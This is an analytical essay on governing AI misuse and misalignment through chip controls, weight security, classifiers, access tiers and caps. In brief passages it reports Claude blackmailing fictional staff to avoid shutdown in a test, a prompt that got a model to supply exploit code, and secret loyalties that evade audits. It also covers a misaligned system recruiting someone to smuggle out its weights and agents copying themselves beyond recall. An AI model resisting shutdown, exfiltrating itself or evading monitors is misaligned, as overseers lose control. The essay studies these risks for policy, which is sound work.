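Hendrycks and his co-authors think defenders' own use of AI will help in some areas but not in others. Developers can quickly fix flaws in frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser. Power grids and water systems may run on unrepaired software for years or decades, because they cannot stop operating or because the supplier has gone out of business. Vaccines also take much longer to develop than an engineered virus takes to spread. Hendrycks and his co-authors would therefore let a technology spread freely if it favours defenders,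 and restrict it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe.

### Three ways to keep AI from rogue actors

*Superintelligence Strategy* expects the great powers to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects. It doubts that such threats would work on "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. It proposes limiting what these actors can do, using measures that governments already apply to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

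The first proposal is compute security, which would treat advanced chips much like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming the chips and the buyer, and officials would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. When an owner declared chips obsolete, inspectors would confirm their disposal so that nobody could resell them. A chip can measure how long signals take to arrive from several known points and use this to estimate its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to tell what country it is in. It could then shut down if it were smuggled somewhere prohibited. Manufacturers could also design chips that stop working unless a trusted authority regularly renews their permission to run.

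Information security protects model weights and research ideas. Companies would give employees access only to what they need for their jobs, and governments would help vet staff and share intelligence about hackers. The danger can come from insiders, such as an employee who believes that everyone should have the technology. Hendrycks and colleagues also want an international agreement not to publish the weights of the most dangerous models, which they define as those that match an expert virologist.

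AI security covers models that people use through a company's service. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter questions and answers, and add "circuit breakers" that interrupt the model when its internal processing turns to weapons. They can also check who their customers are, so that a virologist with a legitimate need gets answers that an anonymous account does not. Because much of the knowledge about weapons is secret, governments would have to run some tests themselves. One proposal is to rely on liability rather than licensing. A developer would be presumed partly responsible if someone used its model to cause great harm, which would give it a reason to keep improving its safeguards as methods change.

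They expect every one of these measures to leak. The strategy relies on an attacker having to get past several of them.

### Small groups and powerful states

These measures work much better against a small group than against a large state, which can make its own models and use professional spies. Hendrycks and his co-authors aim to stop well-resourced terrorists and ideological insiders, and they call security against a superpower implausible. They add that theft by a rival superpower may be far less dangerous than publication, which gives the model to everyone. Closing every avenue of espionage could take years of extreme effort. It would also drive away many of the people who build the models, because more than a tenth of the researchers at most US AI companies are Chinese nationals, and many others would struggle to get a security clearance.

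*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (2025), by Mitch, Malone and their co-authors at the research organisation RAND, is more hopeful. It compares four ways of improving security at AI companies, drawing on seven existing regimes in industries such as nuclear power and health care. It rates only legally binding government standards as having a strong chance of producing defences that hold against a nation state. Such a regime would include in-person inspections, attempts by government experts to break in, and the power to suspend a company's operations. It would also cost the industry most. The other three options are voluntary, so strict requirements might drive companies away. The rating is a judgement based on interviews and other industries, and no AI company has yet worked under such a regime.

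Even perfect security would not keep AI from a state that trains its own. Chinese companies, for example, already build strong models. A smaller hostile state is in a weaker position. North Korea has stolen billions through hacking, so it might well steal weights, but it would struggle to replace advanced chips it could not buy.

| Measure | Against a terrorist group | Against a major power |
|---|---|---|
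| Chip tracking and export controls | Prevent large-scale training, which few groups could afford anyway | Slow it down, but it has chips of its own |
| Secure storage of weights | Can stop most thieves, if insiders cooperate | Uncertain even with strict government standards |
| Refusals, filters and customer checks | The main barrier while the model stays with the company | Little effect, because it can use its own models |
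| Agreement not to publish dangerous weights | Essential, since a download avoids all the other measures | Depends on its consent |

Major powers therefore matter to denial partly because dangerous models could leak from them. One state could guard its models perfectly while a company in another published something just as dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues think self-interest could lead the great powers to cooperate on preventing this. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear and chemical materials because neither country would have gained from their theft. An agreement not to publish certain weights would be easier to monitor than a ban on secret weapons research because everyone would notice a breach, but by then nobody could recall the copies.

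### One model, two levels of access

Anthropic has tried to separate safe customers from dangerous ones. In April 2026 it restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills, to about 50 organisations, many of which build or maintain critical software, so that they could find flaws before attackers did. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to this programme, Project Glasswing. It also predicted that such skills would soon spread, perhaps to people not committed to using them safely, so it aimed only to give defenders a head start.

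By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Somebody still has to repair each flaw, and attackers can exploit it until the owners of every affected system have installed the repair.

Also in June, Anthropic released a model of this class to the public as Claude Fable 5, with safeguards against misuse. The same underlying model went to selected organisations as Claude Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon soon found a way to prompt Fable into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, supplying code to exploit one. The US government imposed export controls on both models, and Anthropic suspended access to the models worldwide. The government lifted the controls 19 days later (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*).

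Anthropic had added an improved classifier, a small separate AI system that detects dangerous requests and blocks the answers. The company said the classifier stopped the technique in over 99% of cases, and US government testers called the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". But the classifier blocked more harmless requests during routine programming. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* calls for a shared industry standard for judging how serious such a bypass is, which neither the company nor the government had when the controls took effect.

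Anthropic has kept the arrangement with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes as the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 is open to all users and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations working in security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, which does not have those safeguards, according to Gangwar's *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics at a lower price* (2026). Security professionals can apply for one of three tiers of access. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's general models block most cybersecurity work because the skills needed to find and fix a flaw also help an attacker exploit it.

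This is a working version of customer checks, and it gives known defenders much more than an outright ban would. Legitimate users who have not gone through the approval process, such as a small firm trying to secure its own code, lose out. The arrangement also depends on the weights staying at Anthropic, because the classifier is separate from the model and a thief who stole the weights would get the model without it. Anthropic also cannot stop another developer from publishing a model that is just as good at hacking.

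### Toner's objection

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, agrees that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that society is not ready. But in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she rejects the conclusion that only strictly denying access can manage the danger. She thinks this would be ineffective and harmful to freedom because of how the cost of AI changes over time.

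Training the best model costs more every year, while the cost of matching an existing model's abilities falls. A policy with a frontier target applies to whichever systems are most advanced at the time, so it can concentrate on a few enormous data centres. A policy with a fixed-capability target applies to any system that reaches a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make smallpox in a garage. Preventing misuse is a fixed-capability target, because smallpox made with the help of a three-year-old model is just as deadly.

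Toner says that an AI task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium each year. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Export controls can limit who builds giant clusters, but they cannot stop somebody from putting eight chips in a basement. A regime that tried to keep up would have to watch more and more people and would catch a smaller share of them.

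Bostrom argues that if the dangerous materials were everywhere, governments could survive a Type-1 vulnerability only by intercepting people as they began to prepare an attack. In his illustration, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI systems analyse the recordings, and officials investigate anything suspicious. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of global output to cover the whole world. He doesn't claim that it would be worth it, and he mostly leaves the well-known dangers of mass surveillance out of the paper. But having to deny people an ability indefinitely, while it became steadily cheaper, would push governments toward this kind of surveillance.

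Some supporters of open-weight models conclude from this that governments should not restrict anything, which Toner thinks leaves the original problem unsolved. She proposes using the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. During that time people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Against cyberattacks, governments could train the operators of power and water systems, and software companies could build the best models' skills into defensive products. Against pathogens, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, monitor outbreaks and prepare to produce vaccines quickly. Toner is not an expert in either field and offers these as examples.

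Her plan still includes a limited role for denying access. Holding back open versions of a new model for months or years makes the buffer longer. Better forecasting also lengthens it, because preparations can begin earlier. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. OpenAI had just reported that its systems were "on the cusp" of giving such help.

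Toner disagrees with Hendrycks and colleagues less than her title suggests. She takes them to want indefinite denial, and their analogy with nuclear weapons does suggest this. However, they also write that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution to malicious use" and that it gives governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. Both sides would delay the spread of dangerous models and use the delay to prepare. They disagree mostly about how much intrusion a longer delay would justify, and whether governments should focus mainly on delay or preparation.

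### The case for resilience

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the objection further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to reorganise around a new tool. They argue that denial is hard to enforce and makes society more fragile. If a handful of companies hold all the powerful models, one theft or bad decision affects everyone, and those companies gain a great deal of power. They favour resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm from any source.

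They also doubt that the model is the right place to stop misuse. A model that writes a persuasive email usually cannot tell whether it is for advertising or fraud. Spam filters, web browsers and bank security checks have more information about what the sender is doing, and they work no matter which model wrote the message. This argument is convincing for fraud, where defenders can learn from thousands of small failures, but weaker for an engineered pathogen, because the first failure might kill millions of people.

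Their argument also depends on time. Slow institutions may delay the benefits of AI, but they also delay defences. A water company needs a budget, a contractor and perhaps a shutdown before it can replace its control software, while a criminal group can start using a new model the day it comes out. Toner acknowledges that this is a problem for her own plan. She is pessimistic about society's chances if AI advances so quickly that several new kinds of attack arrive within a few years, along with economic disruption and possibly a loss of control. Somebody might also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

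### How much time does denial buy?

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score with AI falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 after one year and $6 after two.

This is the price of using a model, not the cost of training one. The MIRI team relies on an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, and with constant chip prices, the cost of training falls much more slowly than the price of use. The table starts from an illustrative training cost of $300 million.

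| Years after a capability first appears | Price of one task | Cost of training a model that can do it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $300 million |
| 1 | $77 | $100 million |
| 2 | $6 | $33 million |
| 3 | $0.46 | $11 million |

After three years almost anyone could pay for the task, but most terrorist groups still could not train the model. They would have to wait for someone else to publish or leak one. For these groups, the most important measure is how far open-weight models trail companies' best private models.

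Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that in early December the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model was about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) put the gap in hacking skills at six to seven months in October. These are averages over benchmarks, and an open model may match a closed one on tests but do worse in a long, complicated attack. Companies also have stronger models that they have not released, so they may notice a danger before the public does.

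If the hacking estimate holds, a skill that first appeared in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, would reach downloadable models in October or November. About two of those months had passed before Project Glasswing took in its second group of organisations. Restricting access to one company's model can't lengthen this delay if another developer is free to publish its own.

A short lag weakens the argument for denial because there is less to gain, but it also leaves less time for Toner's alternative. Six months may be enough to repair a browser that updates itself, but not to replace the software in every power station or to build factories that can produce a new vaccine within weeks. For threats that call for such work, governments would need either a much longer delay, which would require China and other countries that publish strong models to cooperate, or preparations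 that start well before the dangerous capability appears.

Controls on physical materials do not depend on the lag. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make synthetic DNA for everyone, so that nobody else would need to own a synthesis machine. Someone with a free, expert AI model would still have to order the DNA from one of these companies. However cheap the models became, the barrier would last until people could make a pathogen without ordering from these companies.

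## How well does each approach deal with the other danger?

Under denial, the careful company could still build a misaligned system if it were one of the approved developers. Binding the frontier would not take back models the terrorist group could already download.

Each approach gives some protection against the other danger. The amount depends partly on how the risks change as AI improves and partly on which danger arrives first.

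### Does it help to have fewer developers?

With fewer developers, there are fewer chances of an accident. But Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that limiting their number is enough only if the incentive to take dangerous risks falls as the technology matures.

An invented example shows how much difference this makes. Each developer has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in the first year, and one developer's accident doesn't make another's more likely. The table gives the chance that at least one developer causes a disaster in two versions, one where the incentive never falls and the risk stays at 1% a year, and one where the risk halves each year.

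| | Ten developers | Three developers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk stays at 1% a year: after 10 years | 63% | 26% |
| Risk stays at 1% a year: after 50 years | 99% | 78% |
| Risk halves each year: after 10 years | 18% | 6% |
| Risk halves each year: after 50 years | 18% | 6% |

If each developer's yearly risk stays constant, three developers take 33 years to reach the cumulative risk that ten reach in a decade. The extra 23 years are valuable, but the cumulative risk keeps growing. If the yearly risk falls over time, nearly all the danger comes in the first few years, and denial permanently cuts it by about two thirds.

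The example may overstate how much denial helps. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, points out in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that AI companies train and align their systems in broadly similar ways, so their methods may fail together. If all ten developers rely on the same flawed method, excluding seven of them barely lowers the risk. However, the remaining three might take more care because they have fewer rivals, as in the race model of Armstrong and his co-authors.

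Nobody knows which version AI will follow, but there are reasons to expect the incentive to stay high. Better AI makes money, unlike extra warheads, so a government with all the AI it needs for defence would probably still want more. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that advances might keep increasing the advantage of striking first, or keep making political predictions more accurate.

Even if the risk of accidents did fall, support for denial might fall with it. During the Cold War, Western states restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc through a strict committee called CoCom. The weaker Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it once the threat had faded. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that nonproliferation may become harder to maintain as catastrophe seems less likely. Governments would still have to keep dangerous models from terrorists after most people had stopped worrying about AI.

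Denying a country compute could even make an accident more likely if the denial only partly works. Testing and safety research use up compute, staff and time, a burden that researchers call the safety tax. Suppose a competitive system takes 60 units of compute to train. A country with 100 units can spend the other 40 on safety work, but a country limited to 60 by export controls must either skip that work or fall behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that a state with restricted compute is less likely to spend resources on safety, especially if it faces a serious security threat.

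A state with no chance of competing has no such temptation, so the worry applies to states that the controls have slowed but not stopped. China may be one, since its companies build strong models with fewer chips than their American rivals have. But the warning is theoretical, and Emery-Xu and colleagues do not test whether export controls have affected Chinese developers in this way. One possible remedy they mention is to guarantee excluded states a share of the benefits, which can persuade some weaker states to leave the race.

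### What does a cap on the leaders do about misuse?

To see how binding the frontier affects misuse, imagine that a single number from 0 to 100 measures the ability of any AI system. Three points on this scale matter:

- M is the ability at which a system lets a malicious user cause mass harm.
- L is the ability at which loss of control becomes likely.
- C is the cap, the greatest ability that anyone may build.

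Treating ability as a single scale is a simplification. A system may be better at hacking than at biology, for example, so M differs from one kind of attack to another. But it still shows what a cap can and cannot do.

| Order | Example | What the cap prevents | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap below both M and L | C = 50, M = 60, L = 80 | Both dangers from new systems | Misuse of older systems above 60 |
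| Cap between M and L | M = 60, C = 70, L = 80 | Loss of control of new systems | Misuse of any system above 60, old or new |
| L below M, with the cap between them | L = 50, C = 60, M = 80 | Mass harm by malicious users of new systems | Loss of control of any system above 50, old or new |

If the cap is 50 and both dangers arise only above it, no new system can cause either disaster, but the cap does not affect systems that already exist. If a developer published the weights of a system at 65 a month before the cap took effect, the terrorist group could use it indefinitely. An older system at 55 could also cross M later if somebody gave it better tools or trained it a little more. Companies could switch off only the systems in their own data centres.

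A cap at 70 stops the careful company from building the system that would escape its control at 80, but the company can still build, sell or publish one at 69 that would help a terrorist make a pathogen. The cap would also give other developers time to catch up. More companies would reach 70, some would publish their weights, and the falling cost of AI would put the same ability within more people's reach. Protection against misuse would then depend entirely on denial and on society's other defences.

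The cap would help those defences in one respect. It would stop new kinds of attack from appearing, so hospitals and power companies would have a chance to finish preparing for the existing ones.

For hacking, M seems to be close or already past. In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Days later OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. It still planned to release the model broadly, but would at first limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026).

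Amodei wrote that models without safeguards were probably approaching the point where they could guide someone with a science or engineering degree, but no biology training, through the whole process of making a biological weapon. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that its models might already double or triple the chance of success in several relevant areas. These are companies' judgements about their own products, and they have not been tested by an actual AI-assisted biological attack.

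L is harder to place, because a system that concealed its goals might give no warning. But if we have already passed M, a cap at today's level would be in the middle row of the table at best. Other measures would have to cover misuse, and some of them are weak. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make custom genetic material filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus.

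Loss of control could also come first. A system may not need extraordinary abilities to escape control if its developer has given it wide access to the company's computers and nobody is watching closely. M also rises as defences improve, because faster vaccine development and better-maintained software mean that a malicious user would need a more capable system to do the same harm. If L is 50 and M is 80, a government that worries mainly about terrorists might set the cap at 60 and believe it had left a large margin. A system at 55 would raise no alarm in tests for dangerous skills, but its developer could still lose control of it. Only a cap below 50 would cover both dangers, and even then someone would have to switch off any older systems above 50.

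This order seems less likely than the reverse. A system that can defeat the people trying to stop it will usually have skills that a malicious user could use to cause mass harm. But a badly misaligned system might be useless to a terrorist, who needs to steer it.

The ability allowed under the MIRI draft's cap would also rise as training methods improved, because the draft limits computation and not ability. It could start below M and end up above it.

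### The cryptography findings of 2026

Governments have also restrained the leading developers to prevent misuse. The clearest recent case concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online communication private.

In July 2026 Anthropic openly published two attacks that its researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use.

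Later findings were more serious. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US government they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The government asked them to pause this work. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal it.

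VandeHei could not establish whether every company then paused. But Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter told Reuters all three had done so at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency. One of the two people said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had told the government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They were also withholding their methods and adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. According to the companies,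 the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, but they urged a faster move to newer standards, which the findings do not affect. They did not mention a pause, and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

The NSA may go further. Geo News reports that it is considering requiring security clearances for sensitive cryptography research in the AI industry and asking to see any significant findings first. It might also limit what commercial users can do. These would be the strictest American controls on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to restrict the use and export of strong encryption. Reuters could not determine whether the proposals would become formal requirements.

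If the reports are right, three of the world's leading developers stopped a line of research within months of a request, without a treaty or a new law. A government can evidently restrain a few domestic companies quickly when it knows them and they cooperate. But the request covered only one use of the models and did not limit how capable the next models could be or what other research the companies could use them for, so it offered almost no protection against misalignment.

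The pause may not do much against misuse either if foreign developers make the same discoveries. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math". One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the pause has used up about two thirds of the American lead in this field. Its main benefit may be to give banks, browser makers and governments time to replace the weak cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI now expect to finish replacing it in their own systems in the first half of 2027, a change they had expected to take several years.

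### Where the two approaches pull apart

In his 2021 blog post *How to make the best of the most important century?*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described a similar conflict over AI that could automate scientific and technological progress. In his "caution" frame, the worst outcomes come from developing such AI too quickly or carelessly, so countries and companies should cooperate and take their time. In his "competition" frame, what matters most is which government or company develops it first, so the people with the best intentions should hurry.

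The caution and competition frames do not match binding and denial exactly. Withholding research is a form of denial, but Karnofsky lists thinking carefully before publishing among the cautious actions, because it slows everyone down. Chip controls against a rival state, though, belong mainly to competition, and a halt belongs to caution. People who favour one frame often see the other as harmful.

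Karnofsky takes both frames seriously but fears that people will overrate competition, because beating the bad guys is more exciting than avoiding a disaster nobody intends, people are too confident about who the good guys are, and racing ahead can be lucrative. He thinks the right balance depends heavily on how hard it is to align AI systems, and experts disagree about that. In an informal survey of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, estimates of the existential risk from misaligned AI ranged from under 5% to over 95%.

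The two approaches conflict most openly over China. An agreement to halt AI development would require American and Chinese officials to trust each other's declarations and inspect each other's data centres, whereas export controls are meant to keep China behind. Amodei compares selling China advanced chips to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He doubts that most international cooperation on AI will work, though he sees some chance of joint action against biological weapons, since dictators do not want bioterrorism either. A Chinese negotiator who took his view as American policy might reasonably suspect that a proposed halt was another way to hold China back.

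Export controls could also help negotiations by giving the United States something to trade, such as access to chips in return for inspections. It is unclear which effect would be stronger. But governments are likely to try export controls before negotiating because controls are easier. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a state can impose them without its rival's consent. Tracking goods that cross borders is also less intrusive than inspecting what happens inside a country. By the time leaders wanted a halt, years of export controls might have made one harder to negotiate.

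Secrecy causes another conflict, because denial relies on hiding dangerous knowledge, while outsiders need information to check whether a developer's system is safe. The cryptography findings show how secrecy makes a developer's claims harder to check. The cryptography blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that a complete attack, such as the one on HAWK, is easy to verify because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. Subtler results, such as the one on AES, are harder to check. A computer-checked proof can help, but experts still have to judge whether the theorem states the right thing. Outsiders have neither the code nor the proofs for the findings that the companies announced in December.

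Secrecy matters even more for misalignment, because a developer may not know it has a problem. Amodei argues that companies should publicise the misbehaviour they find so that others can look for it. In a laboratory experiment, Anthropic found that Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who were about to shut it down. When Anthropic ran the same test on other major companies' models, they often did the same.

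VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". Such reviews might catch a misaligned system, but outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers look for misalignment or only for skills such as code-breaking.

Companies can avoid part of this conflict by keeping weapons details secret while publishing how their systems behave. Amodei notes that the transparency laws in California and New York do not require companies to reveal technical details about biological weapons. A clearance requirement would be harder to reconcile with outside scrutiny. American AI companies employ experts from around the world, who might have to leave the most important projects. One of Reuters' sources said that some foreign cryptographers could lose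 access to their own work.

### Could a protected lead buy time for safety?

The remaining conflict is between speed and care. Amodei accepts that taking time to build AI safely makes it harder for democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states. He thinks that denial could ease the problem, in an argument with four steps:

1. Democracies cannot simply stop, because authoritarian states would continue and nobody has a way to make them stop.
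2. Chips and the machines that make them are the main bottleneck, and China is several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity.
3. Refusing to sell them to China would delay its progress towards powerful AI by a few years at most.
4. Democracies could use part of the delay to build AI more carefully and still stay comfortably ahead, while a common legal framework governed the race among their own companies.

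Karnofsky mentioned a similar idea in 2021. He wrote that someone who mainly fears misalignment might still want one country to hurry now so that it can gain a clear lead and then take its time.

If this works, denial helps with both dangers, but it requires the leader to slow down once it is safely ahead. The 2013 race model gives some reason to expect that it would. When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is. But the teams in that model care only about who wins and whether there is a disaster, so a leader can use its lead only for safety. A real company can use its lead to sell more products, raise money or get even further ahead. The temptation to get further ahead grows if AI systems help to build their successors, as Amodei expects, because each month of progress then speeds up the next.

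Export controls may put an American company further ahead of its Chinese competitors, but they don't increase its lead over American ones. Amodei recognises this. He expects competition among companies to intensify and make it harder to focus on misalignment, and he concludes that legislation is the only solution. He would start by requiring companies to disclose their safety practices and the problems they find, and add stricter rules if stronger evidence of danger appears. His case for denial therefore depends on restricting the leading developers too, though much less than a halt would.

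A comfortable lead may weaken support for such laws. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that companies and states accept limits more readily when they don't know who will win the race, because they might need the protection themselves. A company that grows more confident of winning may want fewer rules for itself, or prefer rules that keep others out. Amodei, who runs one of the companies that would benefit from a protected lead, reports that American policymakers have largely rejected both chip controls and modest regulation, and blames the trillions of dollars at stake.

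Leading companies' recent behaviour only partly supports the idea that they would slow down. Anthropic already accepts some costs for safety, such as filters that block help with biological weapons, which account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models. Amodei worries that competitors could save money by removing theirs. OpenAI held back Astra's strongest hacking skills but went ahead with plans to release the model while both companies were preparing to go public. Both have restricted particular abilities to prevent misuse, which costs much less than delaying a whole model over possible misalignment.

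The pause in cryptography research is better evidence, because the companies reportedly stopped valuable work while they were ahead. But the government had asked them to stop, and within two months some researchers were complaining about the lost time.

The size of the lead also determines how much time developers can spend on safety. If American developers were three years ahead, they could spend two years on safety and still keep a one-year margin, but if they are 90 days ahead and want to keep a 30-day margin, they have 60 days. Stricter chip controls might lengthen the lead, but Amodei thinks they could do so only for a few years, because China would eventually make its own chips. If developers had not learned to align their systems by then, they would face another close race, possibly against a state that was used to skipping safety work.

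## Which dangers fit neither category cleanly?

A state that skips safety work to dominate its neighbours could cause a disaster whether or not its AI system does what the state wants. Cases like this have made some researchers doubt that misalignment and misuse should be separate categories.

### Two criticisms of the distinction

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk about his research at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. When people use AI as a tool, it is fairly easy to tell whether a bad plan came from the person or the machine. But someone who wants to misuse an AI agent will tell it to carry out a task by itself, and after that instruction the agent will behave much like a misaligned one.

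Much of the technical work overlaps too. A company can monitor its AI systems with many of the same tools it uses to monitor its users for dangerous requests. Catching a system that behaves well until it can pursue its real goals resembles finding a backdoor, a hidden trigger that somebody has planted to change a system's behaviour. A message from one AI system that makes another misbehave is much like a jailbreak, a prompt that a person writes to get round a system's safeguards.

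Ngo uses biological weapons as his policy example. He thinks militaries have probably built most of the worst of these weapons, although people usually imagine terrorists using a model that a developer has published. A state with its own weapons programme will have AI whether or not anyone publishes a model. Someone who mainly fears such states might therefore want more open-weight models, to help everyone else prepare a defence. The problem of misalignment also depends on the setting. A misaligned system on one server in the Bahamas is a very different problem from one that a major military uses everywhere.

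He would replace both categories with the "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AI systems trying to grab power illegitimately. He thinks people outside the coalition mostly don't need to know whether humans or AIs control it. He thinks its size matters more, because the danger from small coalitions is a reason to fear the spread of AI, while the danger from large ones is a reason to fear its concentration.

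Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argues that the word "misuse" covers two different threats. The first is that weak actors such as terrorists gain the power to cause mass harm in fields where AI helps attackers more than defenders. The second is that people who are already powerful gain power over everyone else, as when a head of government uses AI to stage a coup and then to watch every citizen. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests may stop a terrorist, but it does much less to stop the head of the company that owns the model. Shlegeris complains that people justify work on misuse by talking about terrorists, then speak as if that work dealt with both threats.

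Amodei makes the same distinction between misuse for destruction and misuse for seizing power, and thinks seizing power probably deserves substantially more worry.

### A rogue state that builds its own system carelessly

Suppose a dictator gives engineers six months to build an AI system for crushing dissent and punishes anyone who reports a problem. The system turns out to have goals of its own, and the government cannot shut it down. The disaster comes from misalignment, even though the project was malicious from the start. One commenter on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* would count a dictator's failure like this one as an accident, because what people wanted from an AI doesn't matter if they are completely unable to get it.

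A rule would have to apply to the state before it trained the system. Refusals and customer checks would not help, because the state is no one's customer. Chip controls could stop a small state from training the system, which would prevent misalignment directly. A state with its own chips would have to agree to limits. It has some reason to agree, because a dictator does not want to lose power to a machine, whereas a terrorist who wants mass death has nothing to gain from an agreement.

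Other countries could teach a dictator's engineers how to align their AI system, but this would reduce the danger of accidental misalignment while increasing the danger of misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. If the system were better aligned, the dictator would have a reliable tool for crushing dissent.

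### Stolen weights without the safeguards

A thief who copies a model's weights may get a misaligned system without knowing it. To guard against misalignment, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind plan to try to train the model well and, in case that fails, to treat it as an untrusted insider, limiting what it can reach and monitoring what it does. The thief leaves behind those limits and the monitoring, along with the filters against misuse. A fault that the company had contained could then lead to a loss of control.

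When someone steals a model's weights, the harm starts with the thief, but the most useful rule requires the developer to secure the weights beforehand. After the theft, governments can only try to keep the thief from getting enough chips and to strengthen society's defences.

Shah's team also imagine a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to smuggle out its own weights. They would combine the measures against misuse and misalignment, though they say that mixed cases may need measures of their own. Amodei warns that undemocratic governments could seize large data centres that foreign companies have built in their countries and run the AI systems inside. Precautions against burglars and hackers are little help against the state that controls the site, so a rule would have to limit where companies put their most capable models.

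### A user who sets an autonomous system loose

Ngo's argument best fits the case where somebody orders an agent to spread across the internet and do as much damage as it can, and keeps no means of recalling it. The agent is doing what its user asked, but nobody can stop it, including the user. It might also drift away from its orders later. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which sorts dangers by who or what is mainly responsible for them, accepts that misuse can lead to misalignment in this way.

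The user's intention matters until the agent escapes control. Before then, the company can refuse the request, check who the customer is or close the account. Barak (2026), in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, thinks monitoring adds a deterrent that refusals lack. A North Korean intelligence officer who risks only a refusal has little reason not to try, but one who might expose the whole operation has to weigh that risk.

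Once an agent has copied itself, somebody has to find the copies and cut off their computing power, and the job is the same whether a criminal or a fault started the agent. If the user has downloaded an open-weight model, no company can refuse the request, so a rule would have to apply before the developer released the model.

### A model that somebody has tampered with

An employee might secretly alter a model's training to make it serve the employee's own interests. The model would then be misaligned, but deliberately rather than by accident. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines misalignment relative to the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. By that definition, the model can be misaligned with the company's intentions but aligned with the employee's.

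According to *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), outside tests mostly missed hidden loyalties of this sort, while checks on the training data reliably caught the tampering. Rules against them would therefore have to apply inside the company during development, as rules against misalignment do. The company would have to control who can change the training, keep records, and show them to an inspector.

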